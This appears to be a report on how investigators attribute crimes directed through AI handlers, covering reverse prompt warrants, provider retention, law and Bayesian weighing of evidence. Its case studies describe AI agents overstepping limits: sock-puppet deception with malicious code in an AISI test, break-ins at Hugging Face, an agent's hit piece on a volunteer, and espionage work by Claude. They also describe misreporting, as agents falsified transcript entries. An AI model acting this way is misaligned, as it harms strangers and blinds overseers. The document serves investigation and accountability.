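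A shared funding source doesn't rule out a state intelligence service, either. American prosecutors alleged in 2018 that GRU officers had used a bitcoin address in March 2016 to buy a VPN account, which hides a user's location, and later used that account to log in to the Twitter profile of "Guccifer 2.0", a fictitious hacker. In April, according to the charges, they used the remaining bitcoin at the same address to pay for the server that hosted DCLeaks, a website for stolen documents. The alleged payments nearly match the pattern in the invented example, though they were made years before ChatGPT existed. Today, an officer who paid recruits and used a chatbot to write to them could also leave a record of paying for AI. To tell that officer from an autonomous agent, police need to know what was running on the server and who had been giving it instructions.

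## Finding the account and the computer that ran the model

If a provider's model wrote the handler's messages, the provider may still have copies, stored under an account with an email address and a payment card. Police have the exact wording from the recruit's phone and can use it to seek a *reverse prompt warrant*, a court order telling a provider to find the account behind a known prompt or response. Such a warrant can link an anonymous chat directly to a customer record. American investigators have already obtained at least one.

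### The Maine warrant

Since 2019, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a US federal agency, had been looking for the administrator of a group of forums that carried child sexual abuse material. heise online's *Precedent* counts at least 15 forums with at least 300,000 users, all hidden behind the anonymity network Tor. An undercover agent chatted with the administrator, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers that had nothing to do with the crimes. In one prompt, the administrator asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. One answer was a poem in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A."

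HSI used these texts to obtain a warrant from a federal court in Maine. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as United States v. Hoehner and describes the warrant as the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. Investigators asked for the user's name, address, payment details and other conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI sent back an Excel spreadsheet.

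In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn says a wrong match was very unlikely because the warrant covered only an account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy responses. She contrasts this with a warrant for everyone who googled a particular street address, which might find an arsonist but also party guests and someone delivering pizza.

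The case is weaker evidence that the method solves crimes. Nobody has published what the spreadsheet contained, and heise online reports that HSI didn't need it. The administrator had told the undercover agent about medical examinations, seven years in Germany and a father who served in Afghanistan. Those details were enough for investigators to identify a man who had worked at the American air base at Ramstein.

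It is also unclear how OpenAI found the account. Pfefferkorn asks whether the company can search all its stored conversations for a phrase, how far back it can look, how much work that takes, and whether paid accounts differ from free ones. Police need the answers to interpret a reply of "no match", which could mean that the model never wrote the message, that the record had expired, or that the search didn't cover where the record was stored.

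### Choosing what to search for

A long message that mentions a street, a gate and a fee is much more useful for finding the account than a common phrase. As an invented example, suppose a provider holds recent text from 500 million accounts, and one account in 50,000 contains the words "send the video when you finish". A search for that phrase would return 10,000 accounts. If a second phrase were equally common, only 0.2 accounts would be expected to contain both by chance (10,000 × 10,000 / 500 million). This assumes the phrases are independent, but a company that manages delivery drivers could produce both every day.

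The request should allow for small differences between the provider's copy of the message and the one on the phone. An agent typically sends a message by calling a tool, so the provider's copy may have the text inside a block of code, with symbols in place of line breaks. A person may also have edited the message before sending it.

Police can also search the provider's records for the recruit's own messages. If a model answered the recruit's question about the broken-down van, a person or program must have sent it the question, so the recruit's words may be in those records even if the handler rewrote every answer. Agents also commonly resend earlier parts of a conversation each time they call the model. A message from the first week could appear in dozens of stored prompts, the last of which will expire weeks after the first.

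A match may lead to the wrong person. If the recruit pasted the handler's instructions into a chatbot to translate them, the search will find the recruit's account. The text should appear on the handler's account as a response shortly before it reached the recruit's phone, and on the recruit's account as a prompt shortly afterwards.

If police have taken over the recruit's account with the necessary authority, they could put an unusual but harmless phrase in their next message to the handler and ask providers to search their records for it. Hardly anyone else will have typed that phrase, and the record would be only hours old when the request arrived.

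### Preserving the records and finding the right company

As with the messaging company, police should ask for preservation first. American law lets an agency ask a company to keep data while the agency gets the court order needed to see it. OpenAI preserves data for up to 90 days after a valid request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again (OpenAI, 2026). But police who have only a piece of text can't say whose data to preserve. OpenAI's policy requires legal demands to identify the account "unambiguously", and it is unclear whether the company would search for a phrase before a judge had approved the search. When police have only text, the warrant application is therefore as urgent as the preservation request.

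Police also have to decide which companies to ask. A leaked instruction or a classifier may suggest a model, and a card statement may name a provider, but the company that built the model may not have the records. Anthropic says that when customers use the models covered by its retention rules through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, the retained data stays with Amazon. Data from Google's equivalent stays with Google. A reseller may have separate records. An agent may also use several companies' models, as the agent MJ Rathbun was set up to do by its operator, so each provider may have only part of the conversation.

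The request can also alert the account's owner. OpenAI tells users about a government demand before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional. It sometimes tells them about preservation requests too. Police who want the handler to keep using the account should seek a non-disclosure order along with the warrant.

### What American law allows

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs when American companies must give the authorities their users' stored messages. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn argues that the Act covers conversations with an AI model. She points out that courts have readily treated the data that passes between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, and that they have treated search queries as the contents of those communications.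 If prompts and responses are contents too, police need a warrant for them. A subpoena can be enough to get a customer's name or billing details.

The federal government seems to agree. The Maine affidavit cites the Act, although Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied a standard form. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, though in that case it already knew whose account it wanted.

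It is harder to say whether the law allows a search that begins without a suspect. The law professor Paul Ohm, whose work Pfefferkorn discusses, thinks the Act probably doesn't authorise such searches and that they probably violate the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar technique in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's location records of every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. The first stage produced 19 devices, which police and Google narrowed to three named users, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining the location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though the data covered a short period and a company held it.

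The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It left the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to determine whether each step was supported by probable cause and was specific enough about what police could take. A judge would have to ask the same questions about a reverse prompt warrant, so *Chatrie* doesn't settle whether one is lawful.

The ruling may still make these warrants easier to challenge. The majority compared location history to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) suggests this reasoning could protect many other kinds of stored data, though the holding covers only location. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), written for American criminal defence lawyers, says AI prompts are not materially different from search queries. Colorado's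 Supreme Court has ruled that Google searches are private, but Pennsylvania's has ruled that they are not.

The main question is whether the search affects only the account it finds or everyone whose conversations the provider has to check. In the Maine case, police received data on one user, for whom they had strong evidence. But a provider might have to search hundreds of millions of people's conversations to find that user, and NACDL objects to the Google warrant on that ground. A request for one long message sent on a known date is much more likely to survive such a challenge than a request for everyone who asked a chatbot about photographing warehouses.

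### Requests from Europe

A police force in Poland or Lithuania may not know which part of a company to approach. OpenAI serves users who live in the European Economic Area or Switzerland through an Irish company, and most others through an American one. Police are unlikely to know where the user lives until they find the account, so they may have to prepare a request to each company.

OpenAI's policy is to direct police from outside Ireland to government-to-government channels such as mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities ask another's to obtain the evidence. This can take months. OpenAI says it may answer a foreign order directly if the order would bind a company in the requesting country and disclosure is consistent with the law that applies to OpenAI. Under an agreement with the United States, British authorities can also send some orders directly to American companies.

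The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026, provides a faster route. A judge in one member state can send a European Production Order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to reply, or eight hours in an emergency. A separate order can require the provider to preserve data for 60 days. An order for the contents of messages generally requires a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, which should cover most arson cases.

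The Regulation may not fit this kind of search well. It covers communications services and services that store data for their users, so it seems more likely to cover a chatbot with a saved history than an API that stores nothing. It is also written mainly for police who can name an account or another unique identifier. A court will probably have to decide whether a paragraph from a Telegram chat is enough.

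If lives are in danger, a provider can disclose data without waiting for an order. Police might ask for this if they found evidence on the recruit's phone of a second fire planned for that night in an occupied building. They can't count on getting the data, though, since OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received in the second half of 2025.

### How long providers keep the text

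For much API use, police have about a month to obtain the conversations before the provider deletes them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, unless the customer has agreed to different terms, the law requires longer storage, or Anthropic needs the text to enforce its usage policy. Anthropic may therefore keep conversations flagged by its systems longer than ones that looked like ordinary logistics. OpenAI has long kept its API monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default.

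Ordinary chat accounts can hold much older material, because conversations generally stay until the user deletes them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's history immediately and from the company's storage within 30 days. For business customers, Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a six-year default for transcripts of sessions that ran on users' machines in apps such as Claude Code, though the organisation can set a different period.

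Some business customers have *zero data retention*, which means the provider does not store prompts or responses after the model has answered. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring business customers of its most capable models to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. It dropped the requirement in September after businesses objected, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Under the replacement system, these customers will keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud companies, so police would need to find the customer before they could get the data.

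OpenAI's *Your data* says that when the company decides a model is too sensitive for zero retention, it will keep the content in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it. Investigators might be able to obtain those logs with a valid warrant. With true zero retention, there is very little text to obtain. *Our commitment to zero data retention* mentions one exception, for images that may show child sexual abuse, but that exception would not preserve a message about a warehouse.

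Even an account with no stored text should have a customer record. Providers charge API customers by the token, so they need to measure use, and an analyst could compare that use with the times of the handler's messages. If the account was busy whenever the handler replied and quiet otherwise, police could reasonably suspect that the handler used it. But the comparison only helps once police have a short list of accounts, since they can't search for the handler's messages if the text wasn't stored.

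Login records can lead investigators further, or only as far as a VPN. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Proton VPN has received 458 binding orders since 2017, all to identify who had used a particular server at a particular time. The company identified nobody, because it doesn't keep the necessary logs.

### How often police ask

Damien Diggs, a former US Attorney quoted by Winston & Strawn, predicted many more warrants like the one in Maine. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024. The figures in its *Trust & transparency* (2026) for the first half of 2026 add up to 794, about eleven times as many.

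| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

"Content" means prompts, responses and files, while "non-content" means details such as a name, an email address or payment information. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests it received and 146 of the 224 non-content requests. Anthropic disclosed data for both content requests it received but only seven of the 20 non-content requests. It also received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts. Anthropic had received no requests of any kind in the previous six months.

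These totals show that many police forces will have little experience of making such requests, but not how many requests began with a piece of text and no named account. The companies act against accounts far more often than the police ask about them. Anthropic (2026), for example, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. If one of those accounts belonged to a handler, Anthropic may have looked at it long before the police did.

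### When the model ran somewhere else

Evidence may come from sources other than a provider's records. The table lists who is likely to hold it in each case, though practices vary a good deal between companies.

| Where the model ran | Who has records | What they may contain | How long they may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's service | The provider, a cloud company or a reseller | Prompts, responses, tool calls, logins and bills, sometimes reasoning | Text from nothing to years, often 30 days for an API; bills usually longer |
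| A rented server with an open-weight model | The hosting company, and the server's own disk | Customer details, logins and bills from the host; prompts, reasoning and tool use only if the software saved them | Often until the customer cancels or wipes the server |
| A hijacked machine | Its owner, often without knowing | Traces of the intruder's connections, and files the agent left | Until the logs are overwritten or the owner reinstalls the system |
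| A developer's research systems | The developer | Often prompts, reasoning, tool use and the name of whoever started the run | Whatever the developer decides |
| A server in an uncooperative state | A foreign host or provider | Any of the above | Usually unknown |

The company hosting a *rented server* generally knows who pays for it but not what it is doing. Like AI providers, American cloud companies distinguish between content and non-content data. Microsoft, for example, requires a subpoena or its local equivalent for non-content data and a warrant for content. The customer's name may matter less than the disk, which could hold the agent's instructions, its memory files and a list of other recruits.

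Police should ideally copy the server while it is still running, because its working memory may contain the current conversation and the keys to encrypted files. Both are usually lost when the server shuts down. An agent on a rented server may call a provider's model instead of running its own. In that case, the server should contain an API key, which gives police the unambiguous account identifier that OpenAI asks for.

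A *hijacked machine* leads police to the name and address of a victim. The owner of a poorly secured office computer, for example, may have noticed only that it had become slow. If the handler uses a stolen API key, the provider's records similarly name the customer who is paying for its messages. Logins from an unfamiliar place or a sudden rise in the bill would support that customer's denial. Investigators can then look at who connected to the machine or used the key, though those connections may come from another victim.

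Police may never see the server's disk or a provider's records if they are held in a country that refuses to help. They can still collect records of the server's activity from elsewhere, including the messaging company's login records, payment records and logs of any calls to a model in a country that cooperates. These may be enough to identify the hosting company, but they will rarely show what instructions the model had.

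A handler could be running in a *developer's research system*, since the clearest known case of an agent deceiving a stranger began in one.

### One agent and several people who did not exist

In late July 2026, a volunteer who maintained an open-source project received a proposed correction from a stranger on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The correction fixed a real bug but also contained malicious code. Another user became suspicious, tested the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainer publicly. The stranger denied everything. A few minutes later, the owner of a second account joined the discussion and claimed to have reviewed the code independently and found nothing wrong. The stranger thanked them for checking.

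Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* reports that five file transfers went out under invented senders' names, some of them urging the maintainer to accept and release the code, so other people also seemed to want the change. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* adds that the agent switched to Danish for a maintainer who spoke it. The maintainer eventually rejected the change as malware.

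All these people were one AI agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). No one had told it to contact anybody. AISI had given seven models a security exercise in a simulated computer network. The models had access to the real internet, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. The agent searched online for words connected with the fictional setting and found a real project that matched by coincidence. It wrongly concluded that the simulated network would install the project's next update, so getting its own code accepted into the project would help it finish the exercise.

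If the maintainer had gone to the police, investigators would have had two GitHub accounts, messages from people who seemed not to know each other, and a plausible theory that a criminal group was behind them. GitHub could have supplied the accounts' login records, but the agent had used Tor for some of its activity, so the records might not have led to London. A detector might have flagged the longer messages as machine-written, but it could not have shown that the same agent used both accounts or that a government institute was running it.

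AISI's staff could read the agent's log to see what had happened. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram of the case that shows the public comments beside a summary of the agent's reasoning. Before posting from the second account, the agent planned to wait a few minutes so that the comment would look independent. An outsider could have noticed the suspicious delay, but the log also records the reason for it.

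The records also let AISI search much more widely. It used automated scanning and expert readers to review all 122 runs of the exercise, which contained 212,840 messages according to Gooding. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

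Investigators would misread some of the findings if they assumed that each account had one controller. An agent in one run left credentials in public, and agents in separate runs used them to take over the same GitHub account. One agent left instructions for others to follow. After GitHub suspended the account, Mythos 5 appealed while posing as a human. So the number of usernames investigators find could be higher or lower than the number of agents using them.

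Logs can be kept without anybody reading them. The runs took place between 25 and 28 July, and the most serious lasted 34.5 hours. AISI discovered the problem only on the morning of the 28th, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, and it then stopped every run within an hour. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice its agent's false tip in Philadelphia.

Even with the full record, AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed that everything was part of the exercise. The agent's written reasoning contained evidence for both. A prosecutor trying to prove what a human handler knew would face a similar problem, but would not normally have the handler's written thoughts to read.

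### OpenAI's agents and their message board

OpenAI gave three outside researchers a comparable view of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, letting the researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' unauthorised message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

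Hugging Face could have established from its own systems that somebody had broken in. The transcripts suggested that most of the agents did so more to find out how an automated program would score their test than to steal the answers. An investigator who saw only the break-in would probably have suspected ordinary data theft.

The records were less complete than AISI's. Some communication was missing, and the researchers had so much text to read that they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though the researchers say no important redactions went unexplained.

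Some of the agents also tried to falsify the evidence, which is more worrying for police. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter account of the same investigation, says the ones they saw were easy to notice. The agents altered some action logs too, but not the source from which OpenAI produced the transcripts. Investigators who seize an agent's computer should therefore compare its files with records that the agent could not change, such as the provider's own copy or the messages on the recruit's phone.

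The transcripts also showed that one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, though nobody at OpenAI had appointed it to direct the others. Other agents passed its tasks on, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to that agent.

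## Deciding who gave the orders

Few investigators will see transcripts as complete as those OpenAI opened to outside researchers. A more typical case file might contain a detector result, a chart of reply times, a payment trail that ends at an exchange and perhaps one account at a provider. Investigators can weigh these together using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

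### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Before reading the chat, an analyst assigns a probability of 90 per cent to a human handler, 9.5 per cent to an AI-assisted handler and 0.5 per cent to an autonomous AI handler. The analyst then learns that the handler's long messages look machine-written and that the account replied instantly at every hour. The analyst estimates how probable each finding would be if each explanation were true.

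| | Human handler | AI-assisted handler | Autonomous AI handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Probability of machine-like text | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Probability of instant replies round the clock | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| The three figures multiplied | 0.0009 | 0.0456 | 0.0043 |
| Probability after both findings | about 2% | about 90% | about 8% |

The last row is each product divided by the sum of all three, which is about 0.051.

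A *likelihood ratio* is the number of times more probable a finding is under one explanation than under another, so it shows which explanations the finding can help tell apart. Machine-like text is 40 times more probable with an AI-assisted handler than with a human one (0.8 / 0.02), and the instant replies are 12 times more probable. Multiplying these ratios gives 480, which is enough to make a human handler very unlikely even from a starting probability of 90 per cent.

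The same two findings barely separate an autonomous handler from an AI-assisted one. Their likelihood ratios favour an autonomous handler by only about 1.1 and 1.6, or 1.8 together. This lowers the odds against an autonomous handler, relative to an AI-assisted one, from 19 to 1 to about 11 to 1. The probability of an autonomous handler rises from 0.5 to 8 per cent mostly because the findings nearly rule out an unaided human handler.

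Now suppose police find the account at a provider. Its records contain the messages the recruit received, which rules out a human handler, and they show no person ordering the tasking. The analyst gives such records a probability of 0.05 if the handler was AI-assisted, since a person might have given the order elsewhere, and 0.9 if it was autonomous. The products are now 0.0456 × 0.05 = 0.0023 and 0.0043 × 0.9 = 0.0038, so the handler is about 37 per cent likely to have been AI-assisted and 63 per cent likely to have been autonomous.

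The provider's records have a likelihood ratio of 18, ten times that of everything on the recruit's phone. Evidence from the recruit can show that somebody used an AI, but it does little to establish whether a person was giving the AI orders. A probability of 63 per cent would still be far too low for police to tell a court that nobody ordered the fire.

### How the numbers can mislead

Multiplying the figures is valid only if the findings are independent under each explanation, and they often aren't. For example, a team of people pasting prepared text could produce both polished messages and instant replies at any hour. Suppose half of the human handlers whose text looks machine-written are teams like this. The timing figure for a human handler should then be 0.5 instead of 0.05, which raises the probability of a human handler after both findings from 2 to 15 per cent. For the same reason,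 two detectors that flag the same message don't count as two separate findings.

The starting probabilities are guesses, because nobody has counted AI handlers. Published collections of AI incidents can't supply these probabilities. Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people abused its models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The two collections use different criteria and sources, and neither is a sample of handlers.

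The final answer depends heavily on the starting guess. If the analyst starts with a 0.05 per cent probability of an autonomous handler and gives the difference to the AI-assisted one, the probability of an autonomous handler ends at 14 per cent. If the analyst starts with 2 per cent, it ends at 89 per cent.

The 0.05 for the provider's records also depends on how complete those records are. If police have the records of one account and the handler may have used three, 0.3 might be fairer, and the probability that the handler was autonomous becomes 22 per cent. An analyst should therefore report a range and say which assumption changes it most.

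### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, programmers argued in public about whether a person had ordered an AI agent to attack Scott Shambaugh in an article. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library.

An account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make Matplotlib faster. Its profile had crab and lobster emoji, which Willison (2026) took as a sign of OpenClaw, the agent software that many Moltbook accounts used. Matplotlib required any new code to have a human involved who understood it, and had reserved this task for beginners, so Shambaugh closed the request. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how the agent then researched his past work, looked up personal information about him, and published an article that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent later apologised,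 but the article stayed up.

A reader named Robert Lehmann showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the article came out eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software was running the account, but a person could still have prompted the article with a single message in the eighth hour. Shambaugh also charted the activity by time of day and found that it mostly reflected when American users were writing to the agent.

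The article also suggested that a machine had written it. It had the dashes, bold type, headings and lists typical of AI writing, and it contained invented facts. The agent had done the research faster than a person could.

Nobody claimed the agent for six days, until its operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about it, and said most later messages were only a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. After complaints, the operator told the agent to "act more professional".

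The operator's post had spelling mistakes and a more wandering style than the agent's posts. It also had curly apostrophes where the agent's posts had straight ones, so Shambaugh thinks somebody wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in. These differences suggest that the account had two writers, a person and a model, but they don't show which of them wanted the article.

The operator also published SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole. It contained no order to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. An OpenClaw agent can edit this file itself, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared.

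Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an AI. (The 5 per cent includes a person prompting a chatbot by hand, whom this report would call AI-assisted.) To support the possibility that the operator directed the article, he notes that nobody could verify the operator's story or the file, and that the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. Somebody also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story spreading, though he thinks opportunists probably launched it.

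As evidence that an apparent AI could be a human impostor, Shambaugh cites an estimate that 54 per cent of activity on Moltbook came from people posing as bots. The estimate appears to be Li's figure for accounts that posted at irregular times, and irregular timing doesn't establish that people were running those accounts.

The 75 per cent is plausible, partly because people set up OpenClaw agents to run unattended. An investigator should start with a much higher probability of autonomy for such an agent than for a stranger on Telegram who wants a warehouse burned. But most of the evidence that nobody ordered the article comes from the operator, who had an obvious reason to say so, and from the agent. The agent wrote in one comment that guidance about not arguing with maintainers had come only after the incident, and that it had given itself that guidance. Shambaugh advises against relying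 on the comment.

In a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), a blog post about the case, Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. He is right about the evidence needed. The dated versions of SOUL.md and every message the operator sent the agent before the article appeared would probably have settled the question. Shambaugh asked for the history of SOUL.md, but the only activity logs he had were from GitHub. The providers' copies of the messages would be more trustworthy than the operator's, which the operator could have edited, but they were split among several companies.

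Shambaugh believes the exact answer matters little to the rest of us, because personal attacks are now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. But it matters to police, who may have to decide whether to charge the operator.

### What a full transcript makes possible

An investigator with the complete transcript and access to the same model could also run an experiment. Anthropic did this after its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests in 2026. It edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model, Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

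Police could run a similar test by deleting the operator's last message and checking whether the model still proposes the fire. If it does so in 90 of 100 runs, the message probably made little difference. If it never does, the message looks more like an order, even if it wasn't worded as one. The provider would need to have kept that version of the model, and a defence lawyer could reasonably question whether the edited transcript was realistic.

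The model's written reasoning can also help. SecurityWeek reports that in one of the incidents, 87 per cent of the reasoning treated the target as part of the authorised exercise, and only 1 per cent raised the possibility that it belonged to an outsider. If the target had been a warehouse, police might learn from such reasoning what the operator had led the model to believe.

### When people chose the targets

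A log full of machine activity can make an operation look more autonomous than it was. The best-documented example is the Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which Anthropic's model Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and confirmed break-ins at a handful of the roughly 30 targets.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how people and Claude divided the work. A person typed in each target, and Claude then looked for weaknesses, often in several organisations at once. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a network, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to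 twenty minutes approving what to steal.

The company inferred Claude's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, at several per second, faster than any person could type. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, which suggests it was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for someone to read. The hacked organisations could have noticed the speed, but only someone with the account records could see that a person was choosing the target.

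Those few minutes of human activity show who gave the orders, but an investigator who read a random tenth of the log could easily miss them. The activity may also look innocent. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and they split the attack into tasks that each seemed harmless. Similarly, a provider's records might appear to show no person ordering an arson attack because the order reads like a request for a property survey.

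The model's own notes need checking as well, because Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work. The report gives Anthropic's conclusion about the Chinese state's role but not the evidence behind it, so outsiders have to take it on trust.

### False accounts of the handler

An AI handler could falsely tell a recruit that it works for Russian intelligence. It could imitate the many published accounts of real cases, and the recruit would repeat the claim to police in good faith. A counterintelligence service should therefore look for links to a state that don't depend on anything the handler wrote, such as a payment from a wallet used in an earlier state case, or a server already known to belong to a state group. The absence of such links is weaker evidence against state involvement, because an intelligence service can use a new wallet.

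A state service has more to gain from the opposite lie, because a government that believes a rogue AI burned down the warehouse has no reason to expel diplomats. Krook suggests that the recruit's messages might help establish responsibility when nobody can find the user, for instance if the agent writes that its user asked for one thing and it has decided to ask for another. Police should preserve such a message, but a person could have typed it, and an AI agent may also misreport its instructions. Police can't verify the message without the log of the session that produced it.

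An intelligence service might also give an AI agent a broad order and let it choose the details. If an officer tells the agent to disrupt aid to Ukraine and the agent picks which warehouse to target, a person has still ordered the campaign, so this is an AI-assisted handler. The officer's order might be a single sentence in the agent's log, recorded weeks before the agent's long reasoning about which building to choose.

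Once police trace an account to its owner, the owner may blame the agent, truthfully or not. Police can check this claim against file dates and the provider's records. If the instruction file is newer than the fire, or the provider's copy of the prompts differs from the owner's, the owner needs to explain the discrepancy. Police can also consider what the owner did after learning of the harm, though someone who leaves an agent running may be careless or curious rather than guilty.

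People may also claim an agent that isn't theirs. Shambaugh guarded against this by asking any claimant to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This proves that the claimant controls the account at the time of the test, but not that they controlled it during the attack.

False material can come from people with no part in the case. Shambaugh found that an Ars Technica article about the attack attributed quotations to him that he had never written, and the outlet later admitted they were AI-generated. An analyst who used the article as evidence would have relied on quotations made up by a second AI.

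### What the answer changes in law

If a recruit helped but did not light the fire, guilt depends on what the recruit knew. Krook, whose analysis mainly concerns English law, cites *Johnson v Youden* (1950), in which the court held that a person who helps with an offence can be convicted only if they know at least the essential facts that make it one. Somebody who photographed a gate for what seemed to be an insurance survey may therefore have committed no crime, although deliberately avoiding questions might count as knowledge.

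If the recruit is innocent, the planner can still be guilty under the doctrine of innocent agency. Krook's example is *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, not the wife. An officer who uses an AI to brief an unwitting recruit is in a similar position to the husband. But the doctrine applies only if a person further up the chain is guilty, so there may be nobody to convict if the AI itself chose the crime.

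The *user*, the person who set up the agent, is clearly liable for ordering the crime. A few words of approval may also be enough. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), where the court said that a husband who replied "oh goody" on hearing that another man intended to kill the husband's wife would be giving enough encouragement. An operator who answers a proposed arson with "respond how you want" could therefore be liable, but prosecutors would have to prove that the operator understood the plan and meant to encourage it.

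Krook's account is less reliable on agents that exceed their orders. Krook writes that a user who orders one crime can be liable for a bigger one of the same kind if the user foresaw that it might happen, and cites a 1985 case. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule and held that foresight is only evidence of intention. So if a user orders graffiti and the agent arranges a fire, convicting the user of arson would be harder than Krook suggests.

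Krook also says that people who help are generally not liable if the planned crime never happens. But since the Serious Crime Act 2007, it has been an offence in England to assist or encourage a crime even if nobody commits it. A recruit who photographed a warehouse, knowing why the handler wanted the pictures, might therefore be liable even if police prevented the fire.

The *developer* of the model is the hardest party to prosecute. Criminal law rarely punishes a failure to act, and a developer can argue that a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards. American prosecutors would face similar problems. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that some legal experts expect an extremely high burden in any criminal case over the summer's AI break-ins, because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to hack other networks. FBI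 Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. Victims may have better prospects in civil court.

Krook proposes several reforms. One would make developers strictly liable, without proof of intent or negligence, when their agents cause large-scale harm. Another, modelled on the Animals Act 1971, would treat a user like the keeper of a dangerous animal. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, made a similar comparison, telling the Associated Press that a tiger's owner is responsible for locking its cage. The comparison works best when the user had some warning. Krook concedes that if agents misbehave only rarely and at random, a user may have no way to know that a particular one is dangerous.

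Krook would extend strict liability to recruits as well, for risks that are common knowledge. This seems much harder to defend, because workers on RentAHuman can't reliably tell whether a person or a program has hired them, and photographing a building is a normal job there. A strict rule might punish the person with the least information, mainly because police could find them. Krook recognises the danger and notes that when nobody can identify the user, the authorities have a strong incentive to hold the recruit responsible.

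The gap in the law may also be smaller than Krook's tally implies. Five of the nine combinations without liability concern the AI agent itself, which no court can convict in any scenario. A recruit with the necessary knowledge is liable in all five scenarios. The serious gap arises when the recruit was innocent and no person wanted the crime.

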